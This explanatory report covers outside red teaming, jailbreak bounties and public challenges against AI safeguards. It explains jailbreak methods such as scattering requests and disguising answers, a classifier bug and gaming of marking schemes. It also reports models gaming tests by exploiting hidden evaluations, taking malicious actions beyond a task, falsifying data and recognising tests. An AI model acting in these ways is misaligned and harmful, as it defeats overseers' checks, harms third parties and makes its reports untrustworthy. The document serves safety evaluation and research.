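# External red teaming, bug bounties and public jailbreak challenges as lasting institutions

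## What outside testing of AI safeguards is, and what it would mean for it to last

In outside testing of AI safeguards, people who do not work for an AI developer try, with its permission, to make its models misbehave so that the developer can fix the flaws they find. Practitioners call this external red teaming, after military and computer security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. In an early case, at the start of 2022, OpenAI asked outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Developers and governments have since recruited specialists, offered bounties (payments for reported flaws that meet published conditions), held public competitions and founded state testing institutes. How much of this work will last depends on how much of it remains useful for testing models much more capable than their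 predecessors.

### What protects a hosted model

Most leading commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Every request and answer passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can put checks around the model as well as inside it. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Anthropic lists four layers of safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

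Before release, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, which is called safety training or refusal training. On its own, this training is fairly weak protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested a Claude model against a set of attempts to get around its safeguards. The model alone refused 14% of them, and with classifiers added, the system refused over 95%.

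A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. To build theirs, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples for each kind. One classifier read the user's request. A second read the answer as the model produced it, estimated at each new word fragment how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Together, the classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic team (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent alone. They then added a screen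 that needs less compute and passed only about a tenth of the traffic on to the main classifier.

Setting a classifier's threshold means weighing the harm of missing dangerous requests against the harm of blocking harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A tester who gets one of those requests through has beaten the classifier but probably hasn't obtained anything dangerous.

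Account checks determine who may use which version of a model. Anthropic lets some users work without certain classifiers, but its staff first check by hand whether the user's organisation is legitimate, follows company policy and keeps its information secure. Staff and software later monitor past traffic for patterns of misuse, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for new attacks and leaked credentials. Testing only the model and its classifiers gives no information about the account checks or the monitoring.

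### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A harmless example would be getting a model to recite its system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, after its developer has told it to keep them private. An attacker would gain nothing by doing this to Claude, since Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably works on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed and specific harmful information. They worry most about a non-expert who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person needs answers to many questions, cannot check them for mistakes, and needs instructions rather than general knowledge. One leaked answer would therefore help them little, but a universal jailbreak would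 in effect give them a model with no safeguards.

Applying that definition requires a list of questions and a pass mark. Anthropic gave bounty hunters ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. To judge detail, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write a marking scheme for each question, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. That pass mark is a convention, and a different one could give a different number of universal jailbreaks from the same attempts. People also disagree about what counts as an ordinary jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that when a hacker claimed one shortly after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

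### The four arrangements

Outsiders have become involved in this work in four main ways. The government bodies in the table are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Access | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
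| Recruited experts | Specialists whom the developer selects | Often unreleased versions, with or without safeguards | Usually the developer | The developer; the public may get a summary | 2022 |
| Bounties for universal jailbreaks | Researchers who accept an invitation or apply | A guarded model, sometimes before release | The developer, for each valid finding | The developer, at least at first | 2024 |
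| Public competitions on online platforms ("arenas") | Anyone who registers | Several models under common rules | Sponsors, through a prize fund | Organisers and sponsors; the public often gets overall results | 2024 |
| Government institutes | Public employees and their contractors | Unreleased models and their safeguards, by agreement | Taxpayers, with some help in kind from developers | The developer and the government; the public sees part | 2023 |

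The rows overlap in practice. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues thank testers from UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, in a paper based mostly on a bounty programme.

The access column matters because a tester's access affects what they can find. As OpenAI pointed out in 2024, a tester who gets an early model without its safeguards can discover what new dangers the model brings, but learns little about gaps in the safeguards that the developer plans to add. Bounty hunters who fail to get past a model's safeguards, on the other hand, may not learn what the model could do without them.

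### Skills, relationships and procedures

Any of these arrangements can stop (a company can close a bounty, a government can cut a budget) and still leave something behind.

The most obvious thing that remains is testers' skill. Getting past a classifier takes a different skill from judging the output, and a gifted jailbreaker may not know whether the chemistry is correct. OpenAI warned that the skill of judging output gets scarcer as models improve, because people need more knowledge to judge the risk in an answer. Designing a good test is a third skill, and the latest evidence suggests that models still lack it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an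 MIT Technology Review article. Those evaluations were tests of capability, though, and inventing a jailbreak may be easier for a model than designing a good capability test.

Outside testing depends on relationships in which developers trust testers with access. When Anthropic opened a second bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2025, paying up to $25,000 for a success on an unreleased system, it started with researchers from the previous year's programme. This trust takes time to build and comes with conditions. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without guard rails and could read the model's raw reasoning. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

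A relationship can therefore last for years and remain a poor check on the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the company. Access still depended on company policy. METR mostly measures capabilities and does not specialise in attacking safeguards. But a safeguard tester needs the same things from a developer and has about as much power to insist on them.

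Procedures are written ways to test, grade, report and fix, and they are the easiest of the three to pass on to someone new. UK AISI built Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations, and in January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its in-house software, Vivaria, with Inspect. Before switching, METR ran five models on both systems, and two scored significantly higher on Vivaria. Even a well-documented procedure can therefore give somewhat different results on different software.

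### Three senses of "stronger"

People who ask whether outside testing will survive stronger models can mean several things by "stronger," and each kind of strength puts pressure on a different part of the testing arrangements.

A jailbreak can do more harm when the underlying model is more capable. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could expose abilities that no earlier Claude model had. This mainly strains the relationship between developers and outside testers. The developer has more reason to limit access to a version without safeguards, and testers come away with knowledge that criminals would want. In 2024, when models could do far less, OpenAI listed this "information hazard"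 among the limits of red teaming.

Danger in this sense depends on what attackers already have, so it can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

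Testing can also require more skill and money when a model is harder to break. Against Anthropic's older classifiers, testers found four jailbreaks that answered every target question at half the detail of an unguarded model, after 27 hours on average. Against the newer classifier they found one, and it took 100 hours. One success is weak evidence of a trend, and the testers estimated the hours themselves. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since earlier work had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. If they are right, how hard a model is to break depends more on its developer's investment in safeguards than on the model's capability.

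When testers rarely break a system, it is harder to tell what their failed attempts show about its safety. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all the target questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

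Finally, a model that can act or attack by itself strains testing procedures, because they assume that the model stays inside the test. When METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the final measurement depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

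Testers can use the same ability. In automated red teaming, software or another AI model produces the attacks. In 2024, OpenAI described a version in which one model generates forbidden goals and a second learns to reach them, with rewards for success and for attacks unlike its previous ones. Older methods tended to repeat known tricks or produce new ones that failed.

### How much stronger models have already become

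AI capability has already made a large jump, so it is possible to see now whether testing arrangements cope with one. The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon. METR gives AI agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times skilled people on most of them, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work unattended.

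The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That is roughly a 270-fold rise in three years. Even the bottom of the Mythos interval is more than 70 times the top of GPT-4's.

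The upper figure deserves little trust. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used, which had too few long tasks. METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours. Of the 31 that should take a person eight hours or more, only five had times from people who had done them. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizon also doesn't measure safeguards, so it cannot show that Mythos Preview is 270 times as dangerous as GPT-4 or any harder to jailbreak. It does show that a tester who began in 2023 has since had to work on a very different kind of system.

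Durability can therefore be checked against the record. For each arrangement, we can ask whether the skill, relationship or procedure still worked on the next generation of models, and why. A bounty that a company renews every year out of habit no longer works if it has stopped turning up anything the company would fix.

The "why" is included because one success can be luck or can depend on a condition that will soon change. Sharma and colleagues, for example, devised their grading method for a bounty on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Cunningham and colleagues reused it, with eight questions instead of ten, on systems that guarded the later Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. One likely reason it transferred is that answers are graded against those of an unguarded model, which a developer can replace with a better one as models improve. This may become a weakness, because an answer with just under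 half the detail of a very capable model's counts as a failed attack but could still help an attacker more than everything an older model could provide.

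## Recruited experts and conference crowds, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI at first recruited outside testers separately for each launch. After DALL·E 2, it did so again later in 2022 for GPT-4, the language model released in March 2023. For GPT-4, it wanted people who understood natural science, cybersecurity and the ways a model might act on its own or seek power, according to the company's white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

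In September 2023 OpenAI tried to make this more permanent by opening the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a pool of specialists it could call on at any stage of a model's development. It invited applications in 26 fields, including chemistry, child safety, anthropology and law. Applicants didn't need AI experience, but OpenAI wanted expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, and it favoured a spread of countries and languages. It paid members for their time on projects. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and a project could stay confidential indefinitely, though members could still publish their other research.

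On paper, the network was better suited to maintaining relationships than to building skill. The commitment could be as little as five to ten hours a year, which is enough time for a virologist to judge whether some answers about viruses are dangerous, but not enough to get good at beating safeguards. OpenAI also planned to favour "new perspectives" when choosing people for later campaigns, so it might not ask a member who had learned a lot on one model to test the next. Members could discuss general practice with each other between campaigns, which may have helped them build skill.

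### How OpenAI runs a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues use the word "campaign" for a test of one model or one area of risk, and describe it as a series of decisions, starting with whom to recruit. OpenAI's own staff draw up the first list of areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know where the model has probably improved. Ideally, they start with a hypothesis for each area about what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. For the image generator DALL·E 3, this led them to recruit people who knew about misleading pictures and bias. Outside testers can widen or narrow the list later.

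OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will get. If they test an early version, their findings may be useless by the time the product is ready, because the company has added safeguards or trained the model further. Testing the finished product avoids this problem but leaves less time to fix anything.

Testers also need access to the model. A programming interface lets them send prompts by script, while the consumer product shows them what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI has also used purpose-built platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side. It lets testers explore as they like when it is looking for unknown risks. When it wants to check a known risk, it tells them which domain to test, what kind of attacker to imagine and how to present the results.

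Each tester writes up findings in a set format, usually the prompt and answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and a note explaining the rating. The note matters because someone at OpenAI who is not a chemist may have to decide what to do when a chemist rates a risk "high". Staff then compare the examples with company policy. Sometimes no policy covers an example, and they have to write one or decide how the model should behave.

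OpenAI turns some of the findings into automated evaluations, which it can rerun without the testers. With DALL·E 3, testers found gaps around misleading images, self-harm imagery and jailbreaks that produced sexual content. Staff then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own. In DALL·E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image is generated, so OpenAI used GPT-4 as a classifier to check whether the rewriting model had refused each bad request or made it safe. Testers also noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, which led OpenAI to measure whether one model could encrypt a message that another model could read.

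Automated tests, however, become less useful as models improve. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September 2026, OpenAI retired two older sets of prompt injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them. The company still used jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked on Astra. Attacker models, rather than people, wrote the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak test.

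Ahmad and colleagues are fairly frank about the limits of external red teaming. A campaign tests a model at one moment, but developers keep changing models after release. Campaigns take so much money and staff time that smaller organisations may not be able to run them at scale. Testers have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, which can harm them psychologically, especially if they come from marginalised groups. Early access may give testers with a research project or a business an unfair head start on competitors. Ahmad and colleagues also call for thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find, neither of which OpenAI can supply by itself.

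### Two summers at DEF CON

Other groups let almost anyone test models. In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make language models misbehave at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and AI Village, which runs the convention's AI area, organised the contest, the Generative Red Team Challenge, with White House backing.

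The Generative AI Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 31 was a capture-the-flag contest, in which players score by completing set tasks. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists its themes as information integrity, privacy and societal harm. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The totals imply an average of about 74 messages per person, or three or four per task for anyone who attempted them all.

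*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined the contest and found that crowds with limited time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested.

The organisers of the 2024 follow-up had a similar worry. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that single bad answers can show a tester where to look but don't amount to a proper evaluation. This time participants had to write evidence-backed reports about one system. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from a think tank at Georgetown University, described the new event as "less flashy and more procedural".

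The system under test was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports over two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. A "flaw" meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so the organisers first had to write down what OLMo was for. They deliberately claimed more for OLMo than any model could achieve, which gave participants plenty to refute. A panel from OLMo's safety programme then judged whether each reported problem was important, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the documentation.

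Judging the reports was the hard part, because each was a small scientific argument that needed something like peer review. To save time, the panel made quick checks first, and most reports failed them because the flaw was too minor. The most common mistake was submitting an example of a well-known failure. One working exploit proves that ordinary software has a vulnerability, but a single bad answer doesn't show whether a language model has a systematic problem, because its answers vary by chance and some will always be bad.

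The panel changed the rules during the contest, adding a $50 payment for an interesting single prompt and keeping $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Because participants could mass-produce single-prompt jailbreaks, the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel turned down his individual prompts and again when it ended the small payments. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate general failures, and he finished with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is a rare documented case of such an event teaching somebody to test models better, and it took a lot of personal attention from the judges.

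The panel also found a fault in its own setup. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system only prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal, which would have been stricter. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants had no way of knowing about it. Many of their reports reflected how the organisers had connected the two models as much as any weakness in either model.

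Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation seemed to offer OLMo for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the organisers rewrote the documentation to rule out that use. The change warns responsible users but does not stop the model from answering.

For future events, McGregor and colleagues recommend report templates, a public record of accepted reports and a way for participants to label answers by hand. They also want reputation scores for participants, because spot checks had found claims that participants' own data didn't support. Their most demanding recommendation is that developers consider prohibiting any use of a model for which they can't judge flaw reports. Taken seriously, this would rule out many of the uses companies advertise, and it would become harder to satisfy as models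 improved in fields where few people can check their answers.

The organisers rushed to plan and run the contest within three months, using four separate pieces of software. AI Village hosted it and a SeedAI employee co-wrote the paper, so at least two of the three groups behind the 2023 contest were involved. The data format may last the longest. It came from Inspect, a framework that METR also later adopted. In 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with a tool called Inspect Petri.

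### The charge of security theatre

In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether red teaming made AI safer or was mainly "security theatre", a precaution that reassured regulators without protecting people much. A US presidential order on AI had mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify who should do it, how to organise it or how to manage the risks it uncovered.

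Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises from public reports: OpenAI's on GPT-4, Microsoft's on Bing Chat, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two of Anthropic's and the 2023 DEF CON contest. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six, but none led to a decision to withhold a model. Organisers published examples of harmful answers in only half the cases and often left out the details of their fixes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer had dealt with the problem. Feffer and colleagues also noted that a developer's own staff have a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to block it.

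The researchers wrote that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater", a narrower objection than the word "theater" in their title suggests. In every case, testers had found harms that more systematic methods seemed to miss, so the researchers wanted red teaming to continue alongside other evaluations, with clearer aims and fuller reporting. Their sample may make testing look weaker than it was, because a company that cancels a model after a bad test may never publish a report.

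Developers reply that the findings do change what they release. Microsoft staff acknowledged the scepticism in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) and answered it with their own case studies. Ahmad and colleagues, who cite the Carnegie Mellon paper and thank Feffer for his advice, agree that red teaming alone is not a panacea, but give examples of changes it led to. When people tested the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests to detect any departure from its preset voices.

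DALL·E is a good case for testing the two positions because there are records for successive models. In 2022 testers found that a class of requests OpenAI calls "visual synonyms" could get past DALL·E 2's defences against sexual content. OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that testing was only for show. But OpenAI also chose the testers, designed the fix, made the release decision and wrote the account of what happened. Testers of DALL·E 3 then found jailbreaks that again produced sexually explicit images. Either the earlier fix had not been enough or the new system had opened a different gap. Still, asking outsiders to look for gaps had worked again, and by then OpenAI was turning some of their findings into automated tests.

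Outside testers changed the safeguards, so on this evidence critics are wrong to say that this part of their work was just for show. The criticism is much stronger for release decisions, which the testers had no control over.

### Who the outside testers are now

OpenAI stopped taking applications for its network on 1 December 2023. For a time it said it might reopen them "in the near future". In November 2026 its page still gave the 2023 closing date but no longer mentioned reopening, and OpenAI does not seem to have held another open round. It may still call on the people it admitted.

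Recent system cards report tests by outside organisations with their own staff and test suites. In April 2026 OpenAI reported biology evaluations of GPT-5.5 by CAISI and by SecureBio, a biosecurity group. In July Anthropic reported that UK AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, and Anthropic described the findings as consistent with its own assessment.

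OpenAI reported that Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, tried 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests on GPT-6 Astra. These were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Gray Swan estimated that with 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the attacks came from contests in the first months of the year, and people working directly against Astra might well think of better ones.

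Outside testers now also examine how a model behaves when no one is attacking it. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions beyond the challenge, such as trying to slip harmful code into someone else's open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

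Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. For two of those days it had high-volume access and could read the model's reasoning. Two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied involved six to seven months of testing before release. Those periods cover whole programmes rather than one organisation's share, but three days is still very little time to find something the developer has missed.

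In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning contained remarks about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, so the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. For this reason, and because the testing window was short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

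## Prizes for universal jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

On 11 April 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that it would pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in its systems, but not for jailbreaks. Rewards ran from $200 to $20,000, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*. TechTarget reported that the rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and answers, unless they also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. OpenAI's reason was that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

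Jailbreaks fit badly into an ordinary bug bounty. When someone reports a software flaw, an engineer can usually find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack no longer works. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can train the model to refuse that prompt, but a reworded version may still succeed. If the developer makes a classifier stricter instead, it will block more harmless requests from other users. Bounties normally pay only the first finder, so the developer also has to decide whether the next report describes a new flaw or the old one in different words.

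Severity is also hard to judge because it depends on whether the answer is correct and would help someone do harm, and many jailbreaks make the model worse at answering. Cunningham and colleagues measured this decline with two attacks that got past the safeguards by scattering the request through other text and disguising the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

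*AI Safety Bounties*, a report written in the first half of 2023, suggested two formats that could cope with these problems. A developer could hold an open contest judged by a panel, or privately invite trusted people to test its internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly used private invitations.

### The invited bounty of 2024

Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for other firms, already ran a private bounty for safety problems in Anthropic's released models. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet deployed. These were the first Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

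About 800 people applied. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude 3 Opus, to score their answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people in all. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Some were professors or experienced contractors, and others were newcomers.

Participants had two months to find one technique that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The payment rose with the number of answers that earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic told participants how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could find out which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

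Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across multiple reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

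These scores probably overstate what the participants obtained. Most of the highest-scoring reports came from participants who had exploited the marking scheme. Some reworded a question so blandly that the answer no longer served the harmful purpose, while others elicited very long answers that earned marks through sheer length. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

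The classifiers achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a commercial product almost unusable. Sharma and colleagues had made them this strict to find out whether a robust defence was possible at all.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had connected the output classifier. The mistake let up to 128 more tokens (words or fragments of words) reach the participant after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker benefits whichever part of the system fails. The mistake was a single bug with a direct fix, so an ordinary bug bounty could have handled it.

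### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demonstration had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass them in order.

Participants in the public demonstration attacked a different version of the defence from the one used in the bounty. After the bounty, Anthropic had trained new classifiers from a smaller model, with a constitution about chemical weapons, and these refused far less ordinary traffic. The demonstration seems to have used these classifiers or something close to them, since it covered the same subject. Its results therefore don't show how well the much stricter 2024 prototype would have withstood attacks from the public.

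Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of people who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count probably leaves out those who tried the first question and failed.

Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Valen Tagliabue was the first, but did not use a universal jailbreak. The Decoder reported that Jan Leike of Anthropic, announcing the first success on 9 February, said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

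Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who entered as a team, passed every level of Anthropic's challenge with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged Hunter Senft-Grupp's technique to be borderline universal, because it gave the model parts of the last answer and the prompt had to be reworked for some other questions. Andres Aldana also passed every level, but without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic rewarded all four entrants, paying out $55,000.

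The automated grader was itself a Claude model, and it refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Most users ran it again. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different result if marked a second time, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short.

Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences. However, a real attacker would not have to stop after seven days.

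Anthropic has since conflated the invited bounty with the demonstration. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a "bug bounty program" that found one universal jailbreak. If the paper on the invited bounty is right that nobody found one there, that jailbreak must have come from the demonstration.

### What 3,000 hours without a success can prove

Sharma and colleagues describe the invited bounty as more than 3,000 hours of red teaming. They estimated the hours from usage logs by counting the blocks of time in which each participant sent a query. They set the length of a block by comparing the logs with the hours 69 participants reported. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

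Suppose that every hour of attack has the same small chance λ of producing a universal jailbreak, and that one hour's result doesn't affect the next. The chance of no success in T hours is then e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which a blank record would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

For 3,000 hours, the bound is one success per 1,000 hours. For the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, it is about one per 1,600 hours.

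The public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At the bound of one per 1,000 hours, it would have produced 3.7 on average, so the observed rate is well below the bound. Counting everyone who passed all eight levels gives one success per 925 hours, slightly above the bound. But the rate estimated from the single universal jailbreak is very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, its 95% interval runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

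The bound is too reassuring because its assumptions are wrong. For example, participants weren't equally skilled. If only a tenth of the hours came from people with any real chance of success, the useful total was 300 hours, and the bound for those people is one success per 100 hours. A determined attacker could try to recruit one of them.

The hours weren't independent either, because people learn from their failures. The 183 active participants averaged about 16 hours each if the total was 3,000 hours, or 26 with the mean estimate. In Anthropic's later tests of the same two-classifier design, the people who found universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average, so many of the 2024 participants may have given up too early.

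The demonstration suggests the same thing. If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Effort surely varied from day to day, and the prize may have attracted more skilled participants, but this looks much more like learning than chance.

Finally, the bound applies only to the system that people attacked, which Anthropic never deployed. When Anthropic opened its next bounty in May 2025, the classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues' figures for the older design probably come from this bounty, since that design guarded the same model. They had set it to refuse only 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset. Looser thresholds, a higher reward and more experienced participants could all help explain why people found four universal jailbreaks this time.

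| Test of Anthropic's classifiers | Model guarded | Recorded effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 3,000 hours | None, apart from the connection error |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 3,700 hours | One, plus one borderline |
| Older two-classifier design | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 queries | Four |
| Single classifier reading question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | One |
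| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty; outside experts found some |
| Production system, reported January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | None |

Cunningham and colleagues present the production system as their strongest. It first screens traffic with a probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity and needs very little compute. Participants found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It took 30 hours to find.

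The absence of a universal jailbreak is limited evidence of progress. With 1,736 hours, the same calculation gives an upper bound of one success per 580 hours, which is looser than the bound for the 2024 prototype because people spent less time on the test. At the older design's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, the new test's 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time.

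High-risk vulnerabilities give slightly better evidence. There were 13 against the older design, and the same rate would imply 3.7 against the production system. At that rate, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty alone couldn't have established that the new system is more robust, but it probably is, because combining a probe with a classifier also worked much better than either alone on a stored set of attacks.

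### From events to standing programmes

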